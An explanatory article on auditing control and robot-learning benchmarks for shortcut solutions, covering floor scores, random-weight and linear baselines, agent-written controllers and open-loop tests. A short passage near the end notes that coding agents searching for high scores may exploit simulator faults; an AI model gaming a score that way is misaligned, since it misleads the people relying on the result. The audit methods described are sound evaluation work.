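# Detecting shortcut solutions in embodied and control learning benchmarks

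## What counts as a shortcut in a control task

In a control task, a system acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Balancing a pole, driving a car and putting a bowl in a drawer are control tasks. A task is embodied if the system acts through a real or simulated body. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and neuroscience use such tasks as benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed scoring rule, and treat a high score as a sign of some skill.

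A system can score well on a control benchmark without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. A robot arm may fetch the right object even though the sentence naming it has no effect on the arm's movements, and a game-playing program may win by repeating a series of moves that once worked. Such solutions are called shortcuts. To detect them, an auditor has to find out what score a system could reach without the skill, and then whether a given system reached its score that way.

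### Policies, episodes and scores

Cart-pole, a standard exercise in machine learning, is simple enough to illustrate most of the basic terms. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a hinge without a motor, and the cart runs on a frictionless track. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the rules for the version in Gymnasium, a library of test environments. At each step the controller receives an observation made up of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. It then outputs an action, in this case a push of fixed force to the left or right. The policy is the rule, learned or written, that turns observations into actions. It could be "push towards the side on which the pole leans" or a neural network with millions of parameters.

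The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide describes a cycle of observation, action, reward and new observation that repeats until the episode ends. An episode of cart-pole starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12° from vertical, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, so the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, can be at most 500. Published accounts disagree on some details. *Training spiking neuronal networks to perform motor control* (Haşegan, Deible and colleagues, 2022) gives the tilt limit as 15°, and copies of the Farama Foundation page give the reward threshold as 475 in one place and 500 in another, so an auditor should take the rules from the code that produced the score.

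Many robot tasks award no points along the way, and a piece of code called the success check simply decides whether an episode counts as solved. The success rate is the share of episodes that pass. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, presented a widely reported benchmark of this type, in which a simulated robot arm carries out household instructions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the check has two conditions: the drawer is open and the bowl is inside. The paper writes the quantity to maximise as

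J(π) = E[ Σ g(s_t) ], summed over steps t = 1 to H,

where π is the policy, H is the maximum number of steps, and g(s_t) is 1 if the state at step t meets every condition and 0 if it does not. Because the simulation stops at the first state that meets them all, the sum is 1 for a solved episode and 0 for any other. The expected return is then just the probability of success, which the success rate estimates.

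LIBERO's Spatial, Object, Goal and Long suites have ten tasks each and differ in what changes from one task to the next. Every Spatial task is to put a bowl on a plate. The set of objects stays the same, but it includes two identical bowls, distinguishable only by position. Each Object task is to pick up and place a different object. In Goal, the objects and their layout stay fixed, and only what the robot must do with them changes. The Long tasks require longer sequences of actions and come from a varied set of 100.

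Policies for such tasks often come from demonstrations, which are recorded episodes of someone doing the task correctly. Liu and colleagues supply 50 for each task, made by people steering the simulated arm. Imitation learning fits a policy to such recordings. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the policy receives the recorded observations and is trained to match the operator's actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, and the learning algorithm makes those that led to reward more likely. Haşegan and colleagues trained a simulated network of spiking neurons on cart-pole this way, strengthening or weakening connections depending on whether a push was correct. The two methods tend to pick up different shortcuts. Imitation learning can copy any regularity in the recordings, whether or not the designers knew of it, while reinforcement learning can exploit anything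 that raises the reward.

A policy runs in closed loop when its actions depend on what it observes during the episode. It runs in open loop when it follows a sequence of actions fixed beforehand, such as a list of 500 pushes.

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it in a closed loop to a single-player version of Pong. The ball travels at a fixed speed and bounces off the walls and a paddle. A rally ends in a miss when the ball reaches the wall behind the paddle, and the main score is the average number of hits per rally. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells to signal the ball's position. The choice of electrode encoded where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Every 10 milliseconds, software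 counted the cells' electrical spikes in two "motor regions" and moved the paddle up or down according to which region was more active. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered a short, regular burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of irregular pulses at random sites, and then there was a pause before a new serve in a random direction.

The same team also ran a condition it calls open-loop, using the term in a different sense. The cells still received the ball signal and their activity still moved the paddle, so the actions were not fixed in advance. The experimenters instead removed the feedback about success, so hits and misses had no consequences, and a missed ball bounced off the back wall and play went on.

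### One counterexample and what follows from it

*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of five robot benchmarks, defines a shortcut as a policy that reaches the benchmark score while lacking the capability being tested. A benchmark is shortcut-solvable when such a policy exists. An auditor applying this definition must know that the policy lacks the capability, which is hard to establish for a large trained network. Auditors therefore usually build a probe, a model that lacks the capability by construction. The audit's probe for LIBERO has no component that reads language, so instead of processing the instruction as other policies do, it looks up the task's number in a table of learned vectors.

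A successful probe shows that the score can be reached without the skill, but not that high scorers lack the skill. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a written driving test that a candidate can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing is no longer evidence of driving ability, though many who pass drive well.

A shortcut makes a high score weaker evidence of skill. Suppose an auditor gives even odds that a new policy has the skill, and expects a skilled policy to reach a high score 90% of the time. If unskilled policies reach it only 5% of the time, a high score multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.05 = 18 and raises the probability of skill from 50% to about 95%. If a shortcut lets unskilled policies reach it 60% of the time, a high score multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the probability to 60%. The auditor has to examine trained policies to learn how often unskilled policies reach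 the score in practice, because a probe proves only that one can, not how often ordinary training produces one that does.

### Five routes to an undeserved pass

The simplest shortcut is a policy that ignores its observations, which works in tasks where the same actions succeed every time. Cart-pole would be such a task if every episode began in the same state. Its physics is deterministic, so replaying the 500 pushes from one good episode would earn a reward of 500 in every later one. The random start prevents this. It tilts the pole by up to 0.05 radians (about 2.9°) to either side, nearly a quarter of the angle that ends the episode. An upright pole is unstable, so a small difference in tilt soon requires different pushes.

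A policy can also respond to some of its inputs while *an input that is supposed to matter has no effect*. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, found a clear case in LIBERO's Object suite, where each task has its own arrangement of surrounding objects, so the image alone identifies the task. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy that turns images and an instruction into motor commands and is built on a pretrained vision-language model. When they kept the scene but swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible in it, the arm completed the instructed task in 0 to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%.

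A policy that *memorises a trajectory* uses its observations only to recognise which stored path to replay. This differs from needing no feedback, although the movements may look alike. The policy might tell ten kitchen scenes apart and then reach for the spot where the bowl stood in the demonstrations. How well this works depends on how much the starting positions vary. In the sample scene file that Liu and colleagues print, the centre of the bowl starts within a square 0.05 units on a side, the cabinet within one of 0.02, and neither rotates. A remembered path may well be good enough over ranges that small.

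The scoring can also be at fault, when *a policy satisfies the score without doing the task*. Cart-pole gives a reward for every step within the limits, so a policy that lets the cart drift and would run off the track at step 501 gets the same 500 as one that holds it steady in the middle. LIBERO stops the simulation as soon as its success conditions hold, so an episode counts as a success even if the bowl would have tipped out again a moment later. An episode also counts if the arm knocked over everything else on the table.

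Finally, *something other than the supposed learner may be in control*. In a pilot study for the Pong experiment, Kagan and colleagues let an algorithm choose, after each rally, which arrangement of motor regions to use for the next. It favoured arrangements that had returned the ball more often, so any improvement could have come from the algorithm, the cells, or both. The team also found that its filter was failing to keep stimulation pulses out of the recordings, so the system's own signal about the ball could be read as cell activity and steer the paddle. For the main experiments, the researchers fixed one arrangement for all cultures and stopped reading the motor regions whenever they sent a stimulation command, but they kept a gain that rescales each region's activity towards 20 spikes per second. An auditor should list every such component between the sensors and the score, including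 those that have a good technical reason to be there.

A policy may use several of these shortcuts at once. For example, a policy for the Object suite could ignore the instruction, recognise the scene and replay a path. Fixing only the language part of the benchmark would leave the other two shortcuts in place.

### Easy tasks and narrow skills

Whether a high-scoring policy is a shortcut depends on what its score is taken to show, however simple the policy is. If a short cart-pole formula based on the pole's angle and angular velocity keeps the pole up for 500 steps, it does what the task requires by correcting the pole's lean, and the task is simply easy. The formula would be a shortcut only if someone took the score as proof of something larger, such as that the system had worked out the mechanics of carts and poles for itself. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, the initial placement already identifies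 each task, so a policy that ignores the instructions can still pick the right bowl and set it on the plate. Its success is evidence that it can handle objects, but not that it can follow instructions.

A policy that fails under new conditions has not necessarily learned a shortcut. A cart-pole policy that has only met tilts of up to 2.9° may drop a pole that starts at 10° and still have a real skill with a narrow range. Jiang and colleagues raise this point against LIBERO-Pro and LIBERO-Plus, two earlier studies that altered LIBERO's scenes and instructions and found that high scores fell. The altered inputs lay outside the training distribution, so weak generalisation could explain the fall. Jiang and colleagues instead vary only what already varied in training. If a policy trained with blocks in many positions fails when the blocks leave the few positions of the official test but stay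 within the training range, lack of exposure is an unlikely explanation. Tests outside that range are still useful to anyone who plans to use the robot there, but they measure how widely the policy generalises.

### Writing down the capability claim

Whether a policy counts as taking a shortcut depends heavily on what people take its score to show, so an audit should begin by stating that claim in one sentence that could turn out false. The auditor then lists the observations that must change the policy's actions if the claim is true. To find them, the auditor can imagine two situations that differ in a single observation and ask whether a skilled system would act differently in them. If the official test never varies that observation independently of the others, its score cannot distinguish a policy that uses it from one that does not.

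For cart-pole, the sentence might be "the policy keeps the pole up by correcting its lean." Then both the pole's angle and its angular velocity must matter, because a pole that leans left and is falling further may need the opposite push from one that leans left but is already swinging back. The cart's position and velocity also matter because the track ends at 2.4 units. A policy without access to the position could still do well as long as the drift stays small. If such a policy reached 500, the result would undermine a claim about keeping the cart in place, but not the claim about balance.

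On LIBERO, the claim that a policy "follows instructions" means that a different instruction makes the arm do a different task in the same scene. Goal tests this because one scene supports ten tasks, and in Xie and Alanwar's experiments OpenVLA-OFT completed the swapped instruction in 97% of Goal episodes. The official episodes of Object and Spatial do not test it, because the scene and the instruction always change together. Even on Goal, a policy only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, so numbers would serve as well. Liu and colleagues tried nearly this on Long, replacing each instruction with a string such as "Task 5". Their learner scored 0.33 on a summary measure of success across training, against 0.30 to 0.35 with real instructions in three different encodings, and they found no statistically significant difference. The stronger claim that a policy "understands instructions"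 also requires that rewording a request leave the task unchanged and that a new combination of known words produce the right new behaviour.

People read both control and learning into the score of a cell culture playing Pong, but these are separate claims. The control claim is that the culture moves the paddle towards the ball. If it does, changing which electrode is stimulated must change the balance of activity between the two motor regions. The pulse rate, which codes the ball's distance, has to matter only if the claim includes timing. The learning claim is that the culture improves because of what happens after hits and misses. If so, the pulses that follow each outcome must alter how the cells later respond to the ball. A rising score is compatible with the control claim but doesn't establish the learning claim, because a culture's activity can change during an hour of stimulation for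 other reasons.

### Testing the benchmark and testing a policy

The auditor can use the list to examine either the benchmark or one trained policy. To test the benchmark, the auditor builds a policy that lacks an item on the list, or retrains an ordinary policy without that item, and measures its score. A high score makes every result on that benchmark less meaningful, even for policies nobody has examined. A low score is less informative, because the policy may have been too small or badly trained, and a better one might still score high without the item.

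To test a policy, the auditor keeps its weights fixed and changes its inputs, as with the swapped instructions. The result applies to that policy and may not carry over to another with a similar score. Xie and Alanwar repeated their Object test with a second VLA, π0.5, which completed the instructed task in 28% of the swapped episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The scene reveals the task equally to both models. The instruction had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, but it still influenced π0.5 enough to make it fail at both tasks in those 42% of episodes.

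## Finding what very simple policies score

Before looking at any trained policy, an auditor can measure the benchmark's floor score, the best score reached by policies known to lack the skill being tested. A success rate of 70% means little if a robot arm that never moves gets 65%. The auditor runs a series of very simple policies through the official scoring code, starting with one that does nothing and ending with one that a person or a program writes in about an hour.

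### Six policies to try

The order runs roughly from cheapest to most laborious, so a badly flawed benchmark fails early.

1. *Zero action.* The policy outputs zeros at every step. An arm that takes changes of position as commands then holds still, while one that takes motor torques may go limp. There is nothing to tune. If this policy scores, some episodes may start out solved, or the reward may pay for elapsed time.
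2. *Constant action.* The policy repeats one non-zero action. If there are only a few possible actions, the auditor tries them all. If actions are continuous, a search over a few hundred episodes is reasonable.
3. *Random actions.* The policy draws a new action at every step, usually with equal probability across the allowed range. The auditor fixes that distribution in advance and reports the average over many episodes.
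4. *Small networks with random weights.* These react to observations, but nobody has trained them. The auditor tries thousands and keeps the best.
5. *A linear policy.* Each action is a weighted sum of the observations, and a search or learning algorithm sets the weights. This policy may use as many episodes as the policies it will be compared with, counting the runs they spent on tuning.
6. *A short written controller.* An engineer or a coding agent writes a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code, with a time limit.

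The floor is the highest score among the policies on this list that lack the claimed skill. The first three cannot react to anything, so they lack every skill that involves feedback. The same is true of an open-loop oscillator, which moves the joints in a fixed rhythm. The other three react, so whether they lack the skill depends on which skill is claimed.

A constant action can earn a surprisingly high reward. In a challenge with a simulated musculoskeletal body, a participant posted a *Constant baseline solution ~60 reward* on the forum of AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions. The policy holds 22 muscles at fixed activations, with the same 11 values on each side of the body. The participant set every muscle to 0.1, then raised the values one by one to see the effect. With one setting, the body stood a little longer than usual and earned about 10. Changing a single value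 from 0.8 to 0.886927 raised the reward to about 60, depending somewhat on the starting position. The search took about an hour. A reward of 60 in this challenge would therefore not be evidence that a learned policy reacted to its own balance.

### How much tuning to allow

An auditor who had stopped before adjusting that last value would have reported a floor of about 10 instead of 60. A measured floor is therefore only a lower bound on what simple policies can score. Unless the auditor reports the tuning budget, a reader cannot tell whether a low floor is due to a hard task or too little tuning. The report should give the number of candidates, the episodes per candidate, the settings searched and, for written controllers, the time spent on them.

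Selecting the best of many candidates on few episodes causes the opposite error. Suppose 1,000 policies each succeed in 20% of episodes, and the auditor tries each one 20 times. Each policy has about a 0.26% chance of succeeding at least 10 times, so there is about a 93% chance that at least one of the thousand appears to succeed at least half the time. To avoid this, the auditor picks the winner on one set of starting conditions and scores it again on a fresh set.

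The same problem appeared in practice in *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026), which had AI coding agents write controllers for simulated machines. The agents could test their controllers on five visible seeds (numbers that fix an episode's random events) but were graded on hidden seeds, 40 of them for the walking and hopping tasks. Of 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached a 90% pass rate on the visible seeds in their last run. If a controller passes all n test episodes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five seeds and 7.2% for 40.

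### Guessing the weights

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) uses the fourth policy on the list to measure how easy a task is.

The auditor first chooses a few small network designs. Oller and colleagues used networks with no hidden layer (a linear policy), one hidden layer of four units, and two hidden layers of four units each. Each network takes the task's observations as input. If the actions are discrete, the network has one output per action, and the policy takes the action with the largest output. A linear network for cart-pole has only eight weights.

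The next step is to draw every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Oller and colleagues drew 10,000 networks of each design and ran each network for 20 episodes with its weights fixed. Because there is no learning, the outcome doesn't depend on a learning algorithm or its settings.

Finally, the auditor averages each network's scores over its 20 episodes, ranks the networks and plots the results in three ways. A histogram of the averages shows what share of networks reaches any given score. A plot of individual episode scores by rank shows whether performance improves smoothly or in jumps, and a jump suggests that the networks ranked above it use a different kind of solution. A plot of each network's score variance against its average shows which networks succeed from nearly every starting state and which need a favorable one.

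If a share p of networks reaches the target, the chance of finding at least one in N guesses is 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the expected number of guesses needed to find one is 1/p. Over 3% of the linear networks solved an older version of cart-pole, which stops at 200 steps and counts an average of 195 as solved. At p = 0.03, finding one takes about 33 guesses on average, and 100 guesses have a 95% chance of including one. Oller and colleagues conclude that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms. Running all 10,000 linear networks took about three minutes on a 32-core machine.

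They tested four other classic tasks. In the two Mountain Car tasks, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In Acrobot, a two-link arm must swing its tip upwards, and in Pendulum the controller must swing up a pole and hold it there. The table gives the best average scores for networks without bias terms, which are constants added to each unit's input. The solved scores come from public leaderboards.

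| Task | Score that counts as solved | Best linear network | Best network of any design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 90 | 0 | 96.1 |
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | −110 | −120.2 | −120.2 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −75.6 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −811.6 | −635.3 |

By these thresholds, guessing solved two of the five tasks, and only cart-pole was easy. In continuous Mountain Car, the best design was a network with two hidden layers. The top 0.1% of these networks began at a score of 73.5, so fewer than one in a thousand reached the threshold of 90. Adding bias terms lowered the best score to 74.2, which would have left the task unsolved. Oller and colleagues also list discrete Mountain Car among the tasks that simple networks can solve, although their best average was about ten points short of their own threshold. Because the result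 can depend on the network design, an auditor who reports that guessing failed should say which designs were tried.

A low success rate for guessing is weak evidence that a task is hard to learn. In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) extended the method to twelve tasks, including simulated walking and running. They tried 56 combinations of network design and weight distribution, with 1,000 random networks for each and 1,000 episodes per network. They also averaged the scores of many reinforcement-learning algorithms on each task. The normalised scores from guessing and from learning had a correlation of only 0.139. Learning changes a policy in small steps, and the share of good networks in a random sample is a poor indicator of whether those steps will raise its score.

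The same random runs do contain a better predictor. Furuta and colleagues mark an episode with return r as "optimal" with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return and η sets how quickly the probability drops for lower returns. They then measure how much knowing a network's weights reduces uncertainty about that label:

I(O; Θ) = H(O) − E[ H(O | θ) ]

Here O is the label, θ is one set of weights, Θ is the random variable it is drawn from, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is high when some networks reliably do well and others reliably do badly. Its correlation with the learning algorithms' scores was 0.807. It helps an auditor judge how learnable a task is, but the auditor still has to get the floor from actual scores, so the list continues with trained policies.

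### Linear policies

Much of the evidence on trained linear policies comes from six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where bodies swim, hop, walk or run. Researchers long treated these tasks as demanding tests of deep reinforcement learning. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained policies that multiply the observations, such as joint positions and velocities, by a weight matrix and add a constant. The policies also add random noise to their actions during training, and the table shows their scores with and without this noise. The last column shows the results published at the time for neural networks trained with TRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

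| Task | Linear, noise on | Linear, noise off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 362 | 366 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,466 | 3,651 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 3,810 | 4,149 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 4,881 | 5,234 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 3,980 | 4,607 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 5,873 | 6,440 | 6,482 |

With the noise off, the linear policies reached at least 86% of the network's score on every task and nearly three times its score on Swimmer. Slightly richer policies, which passed the observations through fixed random sine functions first, beat the networks on five of the six tasks. However, the policies were brittle. Episodes began in a narrow range of states, and a walker that moved well from its usual start fell after a small disturbance and could not get up.

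Rajeswaran and colleagues then made the tasks harder, for example by starting the walker on the ground in some episodes. A linear policy could still get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the richer policies. Widening the range of starting states lowered the linear policy's score relative to the others, as a designer trying to fix the benchmark would want.

A year later, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies with an even simpler method. It tries a random change to the weight matrix and the opposite change, then moves the weights towards whichever earned more reward. On Humanoid it found policies that averaged over 11,500, the highest reward reported until then. Across 100 random seeds, the method trained successful policies about 70% of the time on five tasks, but only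 20% on Walker. An auditor who ran three seeds on Walker would therefore have about an even chance of finding no successful linear policy (0.8³ = 0.51).

The score a linear policy reaches also depends on the search method. *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks* compares standard gradient-based algorithms with evolution strategies, which repeatedly sample many sets of weights and shift the sampling towards the best. Evolution strategies solved cart-pole within the first few rounds, essentially by random sampling, while deep networks trained by gradient methods needed around 200,000 steps. On Humanoid, some evolution strategy runs found a linear policy that scored about 8,000, more than the best deep network in the comparison. Deep networks still scored clearly higher on HalfCheetah, the task called Cheetah in the table. The gradient-based algorithms failed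 to find good linear policies for cart-pole and most of the MuJoCo tasks, even where evolution strategies had found them. If an auditor trains a linear policy with a single gradient-based algorithm and it fails, the floor may be far too low.

The comparison also covers Atari games, where the linear policies read the 128 bytes of the console's memory instead of the screen. In Space Invaders, linear policies with 768 weights averaged 1,972 points under the best of three evolution strategies. DQN, a deep network with about 1.5 million weights that played from pixels, scored 1,976. The linear score is a relevant floor for claims about playing strategy, but it is of little use for judging claims about learned vision, because the linear policies received the game state directly. In Seaquest, each of the three strategies averaged below 1,000 points and the best single linear policy scored only 1,470,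 while DQN reached 5,286. Relative to DQN's score, the floor therefore differs greatly between games in the same collection.

### Controllers written by coding agents

Writing a controller used to take an engineer's time, which may be why few benchmark papers included one. Coding agents, language models that write, run and debug programs by themselves, have made this test much easier to run. Wei and colleagues ran three of them (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5) for a total of 330 sessions on 44 tasks. Each agent had an hour to write one Python file that turns measurements into actions, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. Every task started from a file that applied zero action, and the researchers checked that this file scored zero before using the task.

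On three tasks, called parity tasks, the controller had to cover a set distance and reach at least 90% of the average return of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. One session in nine succeeded on Hopper, and three in nine on both Walker and Humanoid. The best written controllers scored 3,450 on Hopper (the learned policy scored 3,532), 5,265 on Walker (4,701) and 6,315 on Humanoid (5,579). In a lunar-landing task, every session matched the learned policy. Each learned policy came from a single training run, and a better one might have compared more favorably with the written controllers. Three sessions per agent are too few to estimate success rates, but one good controller is enough to establish a floor.

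The best Hopper and Walker controllers were close to the linear policies of 2018. They used a weighted sum of the measurements plus a clock for the gait, and the agent found the weights with a search it had programmed. On Humanoid, the agents used textbook walking methods such as SIMBICON, which steps through a cycle of target poses and corrects them for balance. The winning Hopper and Walker controllers failed in every test run when the researchers made the torso 20% heavier, cut friction by 30%, weakened the motors by 20% or raised gravity by 10%.

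When the Humanoid task required robustness as well as speed, two of nine sessions produced a SIMBICON controller that passed under all these changes and a 75-newton push. A reinforcement-learning policy trained with varied physics and pushes did not meet that target. Under 100-newton pushes, however, a learned policy whose training had also included noise and delay stayed up and moved forward in 95% of episodes, compared with 67.5% for the best written controller. A short program can therefore handle ordinary running on these machines, but the best learned policy recovered from hard pushes more often than any controller an agent wrote in an hour.

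Similar results have come from other fields. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) gave coding agents the same observations, actions, rewards and number of simulation steps as deep reinforcement learning on 13 fluid-flow control problems. The controllers the agents wrote matched or beat the best learned policy on 10 of them. In robot manipulation, the survey *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a coding agent that solved Push-T, a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, without demonstrations.

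An agent searching for a high score may also find a fault in the simulator. Garnier and colleagues warn of this and restrict their agents to the benchmark's public interface. An auditor should apply the same restriction and read the code the agents produce. A controller that wins by exploiting a fault reveals a problem with the scoring, but its score doesn't show how easy the intended task is.

### Adjusting a score for the floor

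Once the floor is known, the auditor can express a policy's score as the share of the available range above it:

adjusted score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best possible score or, if there is no fixed maximum, the best known score. An adjusted score of 0 means the policy matched the floor, and 1 means it reached the ceiling. Negative values should stay negative, because they show that a simpler policy did better.

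The push test gives an example. Suppose the claim is that reinforcement learning produces better recovery from pushes than a short written controller can. The floor is then 0.675, the ceiling is 1, and the learned policy's score is 0.95:

(0.95 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) = 0.275 / 0.325 = 0.85

Another learned policy in Wei and colleagues' comparison, trained without pushes or changes in physics, passed 60% of the same episodes. Its adjusted score is (0.60 − 0.675)/0.325 = −0.23.

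The adjustment also magnifies random error. With 40 episodes, the raw score of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.034. Dividing by 0.325 roughly triples that, and uncertainty in the floor adds a little more, so the adjusted score of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.11. The auditor needs more episodes when the range above the floor is narrower. If the floor equals the ceiling, as it does for cart-pole once guessed networks count towards the floor, the formula divides by zero and no score on that benchmark can support the claim.

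When a task has no fixed maximum score, the adjusted score depends heavily on the chosen ceiling. The Humanoid task that Mania and colleagues used gives 5 points for every step without a fall, so a body that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. Their search found policies that stood still, and they had to leave the bonus out of the training reward to get the bodies moving. The floor for a claim that a policy walks is therefore about 5,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used 5,280 as the score a learner must reach on this task. With a ceiling of 11,500, that threshold has an adjusted score of 280/6,500 = 0.04, although the raw score is 46% of the ceiling. Rajeswaran's group had watched policies at this level and judged them proficient, so those policies may well have walked, but the score alone is not enough to establish that.

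The neural network's score of 6,482 in the table adjusts to 1,482/6,500 = 0.23. If the ceiling were instead 6,849, the best score in the 2017 comparison, the same network would get 0.80. An adjusted score is therefore only meaningful alongside its floor and ceiling, which must both come from the same version of the task. Some normalised scores in the literature use a different formula. Furuta and colleagues, for example, set zero at the worst return that any random network obtained, so a policy can score well above zero on their scale and still be below the floor.

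### When the simple controller really has the skill

One valid objection to this procedure is that a simple closed-loop controller is real control. A guessed network that keeps the pole up does balance it, as does the short cart-pole formula discussed earlier, and its high score shows that the task is easy. The policies used to set the floor therefore depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is only that a policy balances the pole, the floor should exclude the guessed network and come from policies such as a constant push, which soon topples the pole.

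The same network belongs in the floor when the claim is about something harder. A network that never learned anything is the right comparison for a claim that a system learned to balance, and studies of brain organoids have used simulated random controllers for this purpose. A linear policy that matches a deep network's score refutes the claim that the task requires a deep network. Rajeswaran and colleagues drew this conclusion about the MuJoCo tasks, which they considered insufficient for deciding which kind of policy is best for control. The walking controllers in *ControlHarbor* do walk, so their returns are evidence against a claim that the task needs learning, but not against a claim that the learned policies walk.

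A benchmark can contain shortcuts even if very simple policies score low on it. The first five policies on the list would probably score close to zero on LIBERO, because none of them can pick out a bowl or recognise a scene in an image. Yet on LIBERO's Object suite, a large trained model completed the scene's usual task almost every time, whatever the instruction said. Finding that kind of shortcut requires a policy with nearly all the abilities of the real one but with a single input removed.

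## Testing whether the task needs feedback

A task may not require sensor input even when the policy has cameras and joint sensors. Before removing individual inputs, an auditor can remove all of them for a whole episode and measure the score. If a fixed sequence of actions scores well from starting states it was not made for, a high score on that benchmark is not evidence that a policy responds to its inputs.

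An auditor can run three tests of this, which need different amounts of work:

1. *Optimise a fixed sequence.* The auditor searches for the list of actions, or the repeating rhythm, with the best average score over many starting states, then scores it on fresh ones. The result is the floor for any claim about feedback.
2. *Replay a success.* The auditor records the actions of a successful episode and plays them back, first from the same starting state and then from new ones. This needs no search.
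3. *Cut or delay the sensors.* A trained policy runs normally for part of an episode, and then its observations freeze, go blank or arrive late.

The first two tests evaluate the task, but the third evaluates only one policy, and its result is easy to mistake for a property of the task.

### Why nobody can balance a pole blind

For cart-pole, the auditor can calculate the answer. Gymnasium's code gives the cart a mass of 1 kg and the pole a mass m of 0.1 kg, for a total M of 1.1 kg. Half the pole's length, l, is 0.5 m, gravity g is 9.8 m/s², each push F is 10 newtons to the left or right, and a step lasts 0.02 seconds. With θ for the pole's angle from vertical and primes for rates of change, the pole obeys

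θ″ = [ g sin θ − cos θ · (F + m l θ′² sin θ)/M ] / [ l (4/3 − m cos²θ/M) ]

Within the 12° limit, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, and the term with θ′² is tiny. The equation then reduces to

θ″ ≈ 15.78 θ − 1.463 F

Without a push, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ = √15.78 ≈ 3.97 per second. The simulator advances in steps of 0.02 seconds. Each step multiplies the growing part of the lean by 1 + 0.02 × 3.97 ≈ 1.079, so the lean doubles about every nine steps.

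Under a constant push to the right (F = 10), a pole that starts upright and at rest falls to the left along θ(t) = −0.928 (cosh(3.97t) − 1) and passes 12°, or 0.209 radians, after 0.166 seconds. In the simulator, it leans 0.166 radians after eight steps and 0.215 after nine, so the episode ends with a return of 9. Other starting states in the permitted range give returns between 8 and 11.

A cleverer sequence lasts longer, but not by much. Suppose two episodes start slightly differently and receive the same 500 pushes. Subtracting one equation from the other removes F, so the difference d between the two angles obeys d″ ≈ 15.78 d whatever the pushes are. After n steps, the growing part of the difference is

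½ (d₀ + d₀′/3.97) × 1.079ⁿ

where d₀ and d₀′ are the initial differences in angle and angular velocity. Over 500 steps the last factor reaches about 4 × 10¹⁶. If both poles are still within 12° of vertical at the end, their angles differ by at most 0.42 radians, so the initial quantity in brackets was no larger than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ radians. That is near the limit of what a 64-bit number can represent at these angles. With the official random starts, a given sequence would survive all 500 steps in roughly 2 episodes out of 10¹⁶.

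The same formula gives a realistic baseline for control without feedback. If a fixed action sequence balances the pole from a perfectly upright start, the same sequence lets it fall after about 37 steps when the initial tilt is 0.025 radians (1.4°). Making that tilt ten times smaller adds only 30 steps. Averaged over the official starts, a good fixed sequence should last about 40 of the 500 steps, so a score of 500 on cart-pole is strong evidence of feedback, even if the controller is simple.

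### Gaits that settle by themselves

Walking and swimming can be different, because in some motions errors shrink on their own. Suppose a body starts a stride off its usual gait by a small amount e, and one stride later the error is roughly k × e. If k is 2, the error doubles with every stride and only feedback can correct it. If k is 0.8, friction, drag and the timing of footfalls shrink the error to about a tenth after ten strides, without any sensing. Engineers call such a gait self-stabilising. A real body has many kinds of error, and a self-stabilising gait must shrink all those that could make it fall, though drifting along the track is harmless.

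Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how far a fixed rhythm gets on five MuJoCo tasks. Each joint i follows its own oscillator, which sets a target angle q_i:

q_i(t) = a_i sin(ψ_i(t) + φ_i) + b_i

ψ_i′(t) = ω_swing if sin(ψ_i(t) + φ_i) > 0, and ω_stance otherwise

The amplitude a_i sets how far the joint swings, and the offset b_i sets the angle it swings around. The phase shift φ_i sets its timing relative to the other joints. All joints share the two frequencies ω, which let one half of the cycle run faster than the other. The equations don't depend on the robot's state, so a computer can calculate every target before the episode begins.

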